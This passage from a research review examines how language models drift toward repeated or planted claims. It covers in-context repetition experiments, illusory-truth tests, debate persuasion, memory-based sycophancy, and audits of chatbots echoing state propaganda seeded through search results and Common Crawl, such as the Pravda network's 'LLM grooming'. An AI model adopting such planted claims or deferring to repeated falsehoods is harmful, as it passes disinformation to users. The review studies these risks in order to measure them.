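| Nothing | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 82.9% |
| One unrelated statement | 95.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 73.4% |
| False statement, once | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| False statement, twice | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| False statement, five times | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| False statement, ten times | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

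These models are old now, but the pattern is informative. The second copy cost GPT-4o 16 percentage points, more than twice as much as the first, and the next eight copies together cost only 7. A model that was only weighing evidence would have ignored the second copy. (The models that compared conflicting tables about fictional people made the same mistake when one table appeared twice.)

Deference or a misunderstanding of the task explains part of the fall in accuracy. When the instructions asked for the "true and exact" answer instead of just the exact one, GPT-4o still got 81.0% right after ten copies. The same change raised accuracy by less than four percentage points for Mistral and Llama.

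Llama 2 gave wrong answers to 17% of its questions even when nothing had been added. The researchers had kept only questions it had previously answered correctly, so its accuracy could not improve in the second round. They also did not repeat the unrelated statement, so the table doesn't show how much ten copies of an unrelated sentence would lower accuracy.

Fastowski and Kasneci also measured uncertainty, mainly through entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. All four models became less uncertain about their wrong answers as the number of copies rose. The researchers suspect that the models become convinced of the false claim, but a model that was merely copying a name it had just read ten times would also show low entropy. The uncertainty averages also cover different sets of questions, since GPT-4o got about 8% of its questions wrong after one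 copy and 31% after ten.

### Tests of the illusory truth effect

*CogBias* (2026) lists the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer, among the human biases worth testing in language models. The effect is harder to test in a model without stored notes because it keeps nothing between sessions, so researchers can't show it statements one day and ask about them another, as psychologists can with people.

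Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, solved this by including the earlier session in the later prompt. They had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, rate 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how cheerful the statement was). The next prompt listed those ratings and asked for 32 more, half of them for statements it had already rated. They ran this 1,000 times and gave the same task to 1,000 people. The 100 statements used across the runs included "Most American homes have a fridge" and "London is closer to New York than to Rome".

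They summarised the effect of exposure with

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5),

where r is a statement's average rating when new, r′ is its average after exposure, and 3.5 is the middle of the six-point scale. For truth, the model's offset was 0.54 and its tilt −0.18. A statement that it rated 2 when new would therefore rise to about 2.8, and one that it rated 5 would rise to about 5.3. The offset for people was 0.26, about half as large.

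In both the model and the people, exposure had no significant effect on the average of the other three ratings (interest, importance and sentiment). This suggests that exposure raised only the truth ratings, rather than ratings of every kind as in the mere exposure effect.

The truth effect also disappeared when the earlier task was to rate truth. The same happens in people, but this is weak evidence that the model has a human-like bias, because the prompt contained its earlier truth rating and it could repeat the number. The model's factual knowledge was also poor. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating every time, while people gave it an average of 2.0.

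### Five feeds and four patterns

In 2026, Bouleimen and colleagues tested these 100 statements on four newer models in a more natural setting. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, choosing whether to share, comment on or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same session, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings, varying the surrounding posts, the rating requested and, where they could, the sampling temperature.

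The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

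Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than any of its other ratings. They attribute the increases in Qwen's ratings to general familiarity. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

Gemma and Qwen differ less than those labels suggest. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, and more than its own ratings for interest and sentiment. Qwen is in the familiarity group only because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Subtracting the average change in the other three ratings still leaves a rise in truth of about 0.5 points for Gemma and 0.3 for Qwen.

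For belief drift, the result matters more than the cause. Gemma's average truth rating for a repeated statement rose from 3.8 to 4.8 and Qwen's from 3.4 to 4.4, so both crossed the point marked "uncertain" and moved towards "possibly true". The researchers classified 65 of the 100 statements as false, so most of the ratings that rose should have stayed low.

The study compares five exposures with none. Because the models never rated posts they had seen only once, it doesn't show whether a single exposure would have had the same effect. It also doesn't separate the effect of reading a post from the effect of endorsing it. In Bouleimen and colleagues' sample conversation, the model shares the repeated post, a claim about women with unusual colour vision, before rating the claim's truth. A model may rate a claim higher because that is consistent with having shared it. The researchers could check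 this in their existing data by comparing sessions in which the model shared the post with sessions in which it did nothing.

Differences between the surrounding feeds accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as differences between the statements themselves (24%). Temperature made no difference to the average effects. Bouleimen and colleagues infer that the models were almost deterministic, but their analysis shows only that complete reruns gave similar averages. Random variation in individual answers would be part of the unexplained variation, which was large.

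GPT-5-nano's result doesn't mean that OpenAI's models resist repetition in general. Bouleimen and colleagues describe GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as resilient in Fastowski and Kasneci's experiment, but ten copies of a false statement cut those models' accuracy by 30 and 40 points. Fastowski and Kasneci put the false statement directly before a question it seemed to answer, while Bouleimen and colleagues presented it as one post among many. Both experiments used models that were small or are now outdated, so neither shows how the strongest current models respond to repetition alone.

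### Debate and persuasion

In real conversations, people who want to change a chatbot's answer usually give reasons as well as repeating themselves. Geng and colleagues studied this kind of persuasion by having pairs of models from different developers hold ten-round debates on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests. They ran each debate three times. Each model had to choose between two opposing statements before and after the debate.

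In free debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and the open model GPT-OSS-120B each in just over 24%. GPT-5 changed its choice more often when the other model used facts and data (72.7%) or appeals to empathy (65.7%). Claude changed its choice in no more than 30% of cases with any technique.

These rates measure changes in how models respond to safety requests and moral dilemmas, not how often they abandon facts. One model had accepted each safety request and the other had refused it, so a change means a model became more or less willing to help. Geng and colleagues attribute part of Claude's stability to its tendency to refuse such requests. The moral dilemmas were written to have no obviously correct answer, so changing an answer in response to good arguments is not necessarily an error.

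Statements changed early in these conversations, while actions kept changing as the rounds went on. A short test could therefore miss later changes in a model's actions, even if its stated position has already settled.

### Reading without persuasion

Geng and colleagues also tested models that nobody was trying to persuade. Six models read and summarised long political texts, seven conservative and seven progressive, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. Before and after reading, the models took sides on up to 51 policy questions, such as gun control and rent control, and chose actions that implied a side. In a separate condition, a research agent searched the web for material about the same works and wrote a report.

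| Model | Statements changed after reading | Statements changed after research | Actions changed after reading | Actions changed after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
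| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Grok 4 shifted by an average of 27.2% across all 14 texts, although the paper's abstract gives that figure as the shift after reading texts from the opposing position. The models mostly leaned progressive initially, so the opposing texts were the conservative ones. Grok changed 34% of its answers after reading those and 20% after reading the progressive texts.

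Research probably changed the models' statements less than reading did because less of the source text reached the context window. Geng and colleagues note that research agents tend to keep short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons. But the difference in the amount of text doesn't explain why the models' actions changed almost as often after research as after reading.

The gap between statements and actions may partly reflect a difference in how stable the two measures are. Geng and colleagues report no control for this, in which the models would answer each question twice with nothing added to the context. Gemini's actions changed by between 23% and 33% after each of the 14 texts, whatever the text's politics, which looks more like a constant level of noise than like persuasion.

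Geng and colleagues' summary gives an average of 23.3% for Grok's actions after reading, but their results for each text average 32.5%. Grok's actions changed more than its statements if the average is 32.5%, and less if it is 23.3%.

The ratings from 0 to 100 help separate real change from noise. After the progressive texts, Grok switched sides on between 14% and 28% of the questions, but its average rating moved by only about one point. Any switch should count as a large positive movement. Ratings on the other questions could have become more extreme and cancelled the switches out, but it is at least as likely that many of the switches were unstable answers to a forced choice. The conservative texts were different. After Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, Grok switched sides on 47% of the questions and its ratings moved 55 points on average, which is too much for unstable answers to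 explain.

The direction of a shift is better evidence than its size, but random changes can also push a model in one direction if its starting answers lean heavily the other way. GPT-5 began with conservative answers to about 11 of the 51 questions, and it changed about 15% of its answers after the conservative texts. If those changes had been random, about six progressive answers would have become conservative and fewer than two would have gone the other way, for a net move of almost 9 percentage points to the right. The actual move was 7.2 points. The progressive texts moved GPT-5 only 1.4 points to the left, but random changes would have moved it to the right, so even this small shift is some evidence that the content mattered.

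### How much reading it takes

To study the effect of length, Geng and colleagues had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from four texts. They chose the texts because they had already produced visible changes. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with the two conservative texts, but with the two progressive texts a shift usually appeared early or not at all.

A longer extract from a book differs from ten copies of one sentence because it contains new arguments and examples as well as restatements. The context window also includes the model's own summary, which had to capture the spirit of the text. A cleaner test would hold the length at 80,000 tokens and vary how much of the text restated the same claim.

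Geng and colleagues tried to find out which sentences changed the models' answers. For ten policy questions, they scored every sentence in six of the texts by how close its meaning was to the question, then hid the closest ones. Even with 200 sentences hidden, Grok changed between 83% and 90% of its answers after the conservative texts. The researchers conclude that a text's broad framing changes answers more than its sentences about the topic do.

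The results with only those sentences complicate this. Grok changed 90% of its answers when given only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, and 77% when given only ten. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was therefore enough to shift its answers. One explanation is that the model can infer the document's political side from either part, and then answers as a text from that side would continue. That would be closer to copying than to persuasion, and would explain why only ten sentences had such a large effect.

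### When the session ends

All of these effects depend on text in the context window, so they end with the session unless something stores the text. Geng and colleagues measured change immediately after each task and left the question of whether it lasts to future work.

The shift could fade even within a conversation. Software that runs long conversations often drops or summarises the oldest messages to make room in the context window, and a claim disappears with them unless the summary repeats it. A user can also dispute the claim, which changes a model's answers more readily when the claim came from a prompt than when the model learned it from thousands of documents. On the other hand, each time the model restates the claim, it adds another copy to the context window.

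Memory features can carry text from one conversation into later ones, so a claim's influence need not end with the conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes the usual design. After a conversation, the system extracts short snippets of text from it. When the same user starts a new conversation, the system retrieves the snippets that seem relevant and formats them for the model to read. In Mem0, one popular system, a language model extracts the snippets, and the system consolidates them before storing them.

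Suppose a user mentions in several conversations that vitamin C cures colds. The memory system might store "The user believes that vitamin C cures colds". When the user asks months later how to treat a cold, the system retrieves the note, so the claim is in the model's context window when it answers. To the user, the chatbot seems to have held the same false belief for months.

Repetition works differently in a memory system than in a single prompt. If a user says ten times that vitamin C cures colds and the system merges similar notes, it may keep only one snippet, so the number of mentions has little direct effect. But that snippet can return in every later conversation about colds. If the model repeats the claim each time and the system also stores the model's answers, it could add a second note that no longer mentions the user as the source. The wording of notes in the extraction step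 therefore matters a lot. The model has a reason to check the claim if the note is "The user believes that vitamin C cures colds", but may take it as established fact if the note is only "Vitamin C cures colds".

Researchers have begun to test this risk, mostly as a form of sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) uses questions whose answers should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's opinions. The model fails if stored beliefs or personal attributes lead it to defer to the user. *Recalling Too Well* tests the memory systems Mem0, MemOS and Zep across multiple sessions and concludes that such systems may increase sycophancy.

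Users want an assistant to remember their allergies and their children's names, so ignoring all stored notes would not be a good solution. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can judge when to use a retrieved memory, limit its influence, update it or ignore it. For example, a note that the user takes vitamin C every day is useful when the user asks about supplements, but it should not change the model's answer to whether vitamin C works.

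Sycophancy towards a stored opinion differs slightly from drift. A model may go along with a user's view on colds but still give the correct answer to anyone else, or to the same user when the question is worded so that the system doesn't retrieve the note. To measure drift through memory, a researcher could state a false claim in one session, then ask about it in a new session with memory switched on and off. Deleting the note and asking again would show whether any effect remained. If the weights haven't changed, nothing should remain, so this kind of drift is the easiest to reverse, provided the user knows the note exists.

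## Skewed sources on the open web and the answers of deployed chatbots

When a chatbot searches the web, people can repeatedly expose it to a claim just by publishing pages for it to find. After Russian shelling hit a historic monastery in Ukraine in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets claimed that Ukraine was responsible. The American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then asked popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All of them corrected the false premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

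Chatbots did repeat other false stories. Each claim may have come from the model's training, from pages retrieved for the answer, or from the wording of the question, and the answer alone rarely shows which.

### From a published page to an answer

A web page can affect a chatbot's answer through training or search. Both begin with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds.

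For training, copies of web pages go into an archive such as Common Crawl, a public collection that adds roughly two billion pages a month. A developer filters the archive, removes duplicates and trains on what is left, so a page published today can affect only the weights of later models. For search, the copies go into a search engine's index. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software queries the search engine, which ranks the pages in its index and returns the best matches. The software puts text from those pages into the context window, and the model combines it with what it learned in training. A new page can affect answers this way within days.

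Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) uses the term "GenAI search" for both chatbots such as ChatGPT and the summaries that Google and other search engines show with their results.

The way a site is built can keep its pages out of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives the example of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites republish state media. Most of these sites load their articles with JavaScript after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages.

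*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the think tank FDD (Foundation for Defense of Democracies), cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media rarely block them, so a search tool may have more state media pages to choose from. Two chatbots can also read different pages for the same question because they use different search engines. According to FDD, Claude uses Brave's search engine and Gemini uses Google's index, while ChatGPT has used a mix of Bing and Google.

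Search ranking can greatly change the balance of sources a model receives. Suppose 1,000 pages cover an event, and 50 of them make a false claim about it. If a model trained on all 1,000 pages, 5% of those texts would contain the claim. But if a user asks about the claim using its own wording, the 50 pages match the query best and might fill eight of the ten places in the search results. The claim would then appear in 80% of the sources the model retrieves. Ranking could just as easily leave all 50 pages out of the results.

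### How models weigh the pages they retrieve

Laboratory results suggest that chatbots would be strongly influenced by whichever claim appears in most of their search results. When Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models conflicting tables, adding a second copy of a social media user's table made all of them prefer it to a government agency's. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually adopted whatever account a simulated search tool returned, true or false. Neither experiment tested a commercial chatbot with a real search engine, and there is less evidence about how those behave.

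Chatbots can treat the same false story differently. Pro-China outlets claimed that millions of people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. In a separate NewsGuard test, DeepSeek, asked in Mandarin, repeated the claim and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot also repeated it, citing a site in a network of 13 fake news sites.

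The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the most direct test on current models. It compared Claude Sonnet 5's answers with and without a block on retrieving pages from 191 sites linked to hostile states. Without the block, 30 of 34 answers drew on search results that included such sites, and with it only one did. But the block didn't visibly change how often Claude agreed with the claims. It agreed in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other.

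Claude may have got the same claims from sites outside the list, from the wording of the questions, or from its training. With only 34 answers, the test could easily miss even a halving of the rate, so it does not rule out a real benefit. It does show that a chatbot can still repeat a source's claims after that source is removed from its search results.

Other evidence from deployed products is only correlational. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have caused the failures, but obscure questions could also explain the pattern, because a chatbot answering them has few good pages to draw on and little relevant knowledge. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and his colleagues found that AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and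 reliable ones scarce.

Citations are also an unreliable guide to where an answer came from. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, reported by NPR, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. In the GDI tests, Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

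A model's answer can contradict the sources it cites. FDD describes an answer in which ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled "more than 50%" of Gaza but cited two pages with headline figures of 70% and about 81%. Those figures covered no-go zones and displacement orders, which are not quite the same as military control, so different definitions may explain some of the gap.

### The Pravda network and the 33% figure

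The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through repetition is the Pravda network, a group of websites (unrelated to the newspaper *Pravda*) that has published millions of pro-Kremlin pieces in many languages. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued that the network was probably aimed at AI systems rather than human readers. Its researchers describe this tactic, which they named "LLM grooming", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

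beSpacific's *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* summarises 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian influence operator. The files describe plans to build websites that would capture search traffic and feed false information to chatbots. They are evidence of intent, but the agency has a strong incentive to promise its clients more than it can deliver.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network and found that they repeated those claims in 33% of their answers. According to Pulse-Z, four of the ten reported that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, an event known only from a staged video. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's description of the tactic, which refers to "the retrieved data" of chatbots. Despite Meduza's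 headline, the audit did not test what any model had learned in training.

The figure soon drew criticism. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard published neither all its questions nor its scoring rules. They also say it chose obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and included in the figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, adds that NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss journalists that an answer counted even if the chatbot only agreed with the falsehood in the question.

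NewsGuard has a reasonable motive for keeping its questions private, because companies could otherwise fix those particular answers without fixing the general problem. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it gives researchers fresh claims and prompts on request, but these don't allow anyone to check the original 33%. That number is best read as a failure rate on difficult questions about one network's claims, not as a measure of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda.

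### A second audit finds 5%

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 through the public websites, as an ordinary user would. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. The researchers asked each question in four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers.

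Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting a false claim, two-thirds warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to known disinformation. The other third treated the Pravda pages as one side of conflicting reports, which gives a propaganda site more standing than it deserves.

The false answers and the citations to Pravda came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible link to the network that was supposed to have caused them. The chatbots that gave them may have read Pravda pages without citing them, found the claim elsewhere, or agreed with the question.

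An informal retest, described in a November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), also found better answers. It used two of NewsGuard's prompts, including the one about the Trump effigy. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. By then, NewsGuard's own widely read report debunking those claims was on the web.

### Gaps in coverage and deliberate flooding

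Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results mainly to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. If the only pages about an alleged secret laboratory belong to the Pravda network, a search tool will return them even if it ranks pages fairly and nobody has tampered with the model.

Their main evidence is which questions led to citations. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions, 20 from questions that matched specific Pravda stories about biological laboratories, and none from the three questions on widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

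The pattern is less striking because 10 of the 13 questions were narrow. If the citations had been spread evenly over the questions, about 26 of the 34 would have come from narrow ones. The 34 citations also aren't independent, since the researchers asked every question 32 times.

A more basic problem is that the two explanations overlap. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to invent stories that no reliable outlet covers, because those stories have no competition. The results would look exactly like the audit's, with Pravda sites appearing for obscure questions and not for famous ones. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some data voids may be artificial. But their audit is evidence against the stronger claim that the network has changed chatbots' answers about Russia and Ukraine in general.

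GDI built its questions around such gaps. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to the researchers, Russia had not, so mainstream outlets had written nothing about it. Russian state media had reported the capture. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large gave eight different replies to eight requests. In some it reported no evidence for the claim, in some it attributed the claim to the ministry, with or without a caution, and in others it stated the claim as fact.

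Across all contested claims, Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that named the source and doubted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers on contested claims and 34% of Mistral's, which better measures how often each model stated a false or unproven claim as fact.

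Claims about events that did not happen are particularly hard for a model that relies on search to check. Reporters seldom write that a village is still in the same hands as yesterday, so there is usually no page stating the truth for the model to retrieve. It has to infer from the lack of reports in sources that would normally have covered the event. Mistral did this in one answer when it noted that the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, didn't list Volnoye among recent captures.

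Flooding the web with a claim can also hide where it started. Lawfare describes how stories from Storm-1516, a Russian operation, pass through many fringe outlets until they appear in search results with no apparent link to Russia. A model that doesn't trace these pages to their origin treats them as separate sources. The use of so many outlets may also be why blocking a list of known sites did not change Claude's answers.

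### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

A claim in a model's training text could affect its answers even when it doesn't search the web, so DFRLab looked for the Pravda network in the Common Crawl web archive. In November 2024, the archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes it easier to crawl.

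A page in Common Crawl is available for training, but the developer may still discard it. Many developers filter the archive for quality and remove duplicates, and articles copied from state media are obvious candidates for both steps. Even if all forty thousand pages were in a single monthly release, they would make up only about 0.002% of it. As with other planted text, their share of the pages about a given claim matters more. That share could be tiny for the war as a whole but close to 100% for an invented event in a small village.

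DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot training, whose training text ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles were published. The claim that propaganda has "already" compromised training data therefore depends on other evidence.

The strongest example is a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved it at least 17 times that year. Given the article's opening, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It did the same with a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster. The model had very probably trained on these texts, though possibly from copies on other sites.

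A model given the start of an RT article predicts how RT would continue, but it may answer differently when a user asks whether the laboratories exist. DFRLab chose text completion because chatbot training obscures what a model has memorised. Text completion is therefore a good test of memorisation, but it leaves out the effect of chatbot training on the answers users see.

A model's failure to recite a text is just as hard to interpret. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, and Llama could not reproduce any that the researchers tried. They take this as a sign that a page in the archive wasn't necessarily used in training. That is true in general, but this result doesn't establish it, because models rarely memorise texts that appear only a few times. Llama could have trained on all of the pages and absorbed some of their claims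 without being able to recite any page.

To find out what a model learned from the network, researchers could instead compare a model trained on a crawl that includes the Pravda pages with one trained on the same crawl without them, asking both about the network's claims with search switched off. Until someone does this, the 40,000 pages are best seen as possible exposure with an unmeasured effect.

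A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can skew training text without a secret network of websites, and this broader skew may already matter more than any one network. NPR reports on a study in *Nature* which found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The pattern extended to other countries with little press freedom. The researchers think state control of the media has shaped the text from which models learn.

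### What the audits of 2026 counted

Several organisations published audits in 2026, and their headline figures range from reassuring to alarming. Much of the spread comes from what they counted.

FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan in October and November 2025. Every question had a neutral form and two slanted ones, and every prompt ended with "Cite your sources." The models cited state-aligned media in 57% of responses. This figure does not directly measure whether the answers were true, because a response that quotes a Chinese newspaper to show Beijing's position counts the same as one that repeats its propaganda.

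The headline figure also depends heavily on the definition of state-aligned. FDD includes Al Jazeera, because Qatar funds it and restricts its own press, and reports that Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time. If both percentages have the same base, only about 5% of responses cited other state-aligned outlets without citing Al Jazeera. Readers who regard Al Jazeera as a partisan but real news organisation will find the headline figure much less worrying. The more relevant result for Russian propaganda is that Pravda sites and the state agency TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine.

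Another audit used a narrower definition, counting only Russian state-attributed sources, and found lower rates. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published it in October 2025 after testing four chatbots in five languages. The Insider reports that the chatbots cited such sources for 11% of neutral questions, 18% of slanted ones and 24% of manipulative ones. An auditor could therefore more than double the rate by asking manipulative questions instead of neutral ones.

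Demos, a British think tank, asked chatbots about 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group founded by the Wagner Group's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, and sanctioned by the EU and the United States. One of the claims is that Ukraine turns dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of responses endorsed a claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, which served the group's purposes. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning about the source, and 52% rejected the claim in some way.

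Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, notes in *AI Manipulation* that the audit covered 3,000 responses. He argues that the group's website contains technical settings meant to attract AI systems. The blog flyingpenguin replies that a common WordPress plugin adds one of these settings automatically, and that the page where Demos published its report has the same setting. The blog also notes that Demos did not check whether the models had retrieved the claims or remembered them from training. Running the same questions with search switched off would have helped to show which.

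OpenAI objected to the choice of model, telling Nilsson-Julien that Demos had used GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. These are fair points about what ordinary users see, but businesses build products on such models, and their customers may never learn which one they are using.

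The audit by NPR and NewsGuard most closely resembles ordinary chatbot use. In July 2026, NewsGuard typed 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. Half the questions asked neutrally whether something had happened, and half assumed that it had. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct response, examined the evidence accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time.

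The standard for a debunk is strict. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could not find official confirmation. NPR was right not to count this as a debunk, since many readers would have stopped before the caution.

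NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, which it counted as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often, even though this test was lenient on search engines. The summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, though Google's did much better than Bing's.

| Audit | What it tested | Main result |
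|---|---|---|
| FDD, March | Citations in answers about three conflicts | 57% cited state-aligned media |
| Demos, July | Claims from one sanctioned Russian group | 16.6% served the group's purposes |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August | False stories in the news | About 75% debunked |
| GDI, October | Claims with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated, often with attribution or caveats |

None of these audits used a sample of questions that people really ask. Google told NPR that the queries in its test were "rare", which is probably true, though Google has an interest in saying so. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can estimate from a failure rate how many people a falsehood reaches.

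### Whether any audit shows drift

An audit can show belief drift only if it measures the same thing more than once. NewsGuard has the longest audit record. In June 2024, the chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 181 of 570 responses (32%), including 29 with a disclaimer, according to Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Its August audits found rates of 18% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. A year later, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported a rate of 24% for ten Western chatbots in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*.

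| Date | Subject of the questions | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | One Russian network's stories | Repeating the claim | 32% |
| August 2024 | Topics in the news | Repeating the claim | 18% |
| March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| August 2025 | Topics in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| August 2026 | Pro-China claims | Failing to debunk, including refusals | 24% |

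Changes in the questions are a simpler explanation for much of the variation in the table than changes in the chatbots' reliability. Reliability would have had to almost double in the summer of 2024, lose all of that gain within a year, and then partly recover. The June 2024 audit, for example, used stories from a network of fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times", which chatbots had trouble recognising as fronts.

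The August 2024 and August 2025 audits are more alike, but the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. They stopped declining because they could now search the web for current events. If we leave out the refusals, 18 out of 69 answers in 2024 were false, or 26%. The rise to 35% in 2025 is then about 9 percentage points, roughly half the 17-point rise in the headline figures. Even this comparison is rough, since the chatbots may have refused the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

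Neither version of the rise shows that any model's stated beliefs had changed. A chatbot that used to say it had no information on recent events could now repeat a false story from a search result without any change to its weights. Individual products also differed from the average. Euronews (2025) reports that Mistral's rate was 37% in both years, although its answers could have improved on some questions and worsened on others.

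The change in scoring matters just as much for the 2026 figure. Lin and Blachez count refusals as failures. The June 2024 audit had 144 refusals, so its failure rate would have been 57% under that rule. Refusals also explain most of the 2026 gap between Western chatbots and Chinese ones, which failed 53% of the time.

Asking different models the same questions removes one of these problems. In an appendix, Alyukov and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4o with its smaller version on their 13 questions, and Grok-2 with Grok-3 on seven of them. They describe this as a limited check and exclude it from their main results. With so few questions, it could detect only a large difference, especially since the same chatbot can answer a question differently each time. In their main test, Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons.

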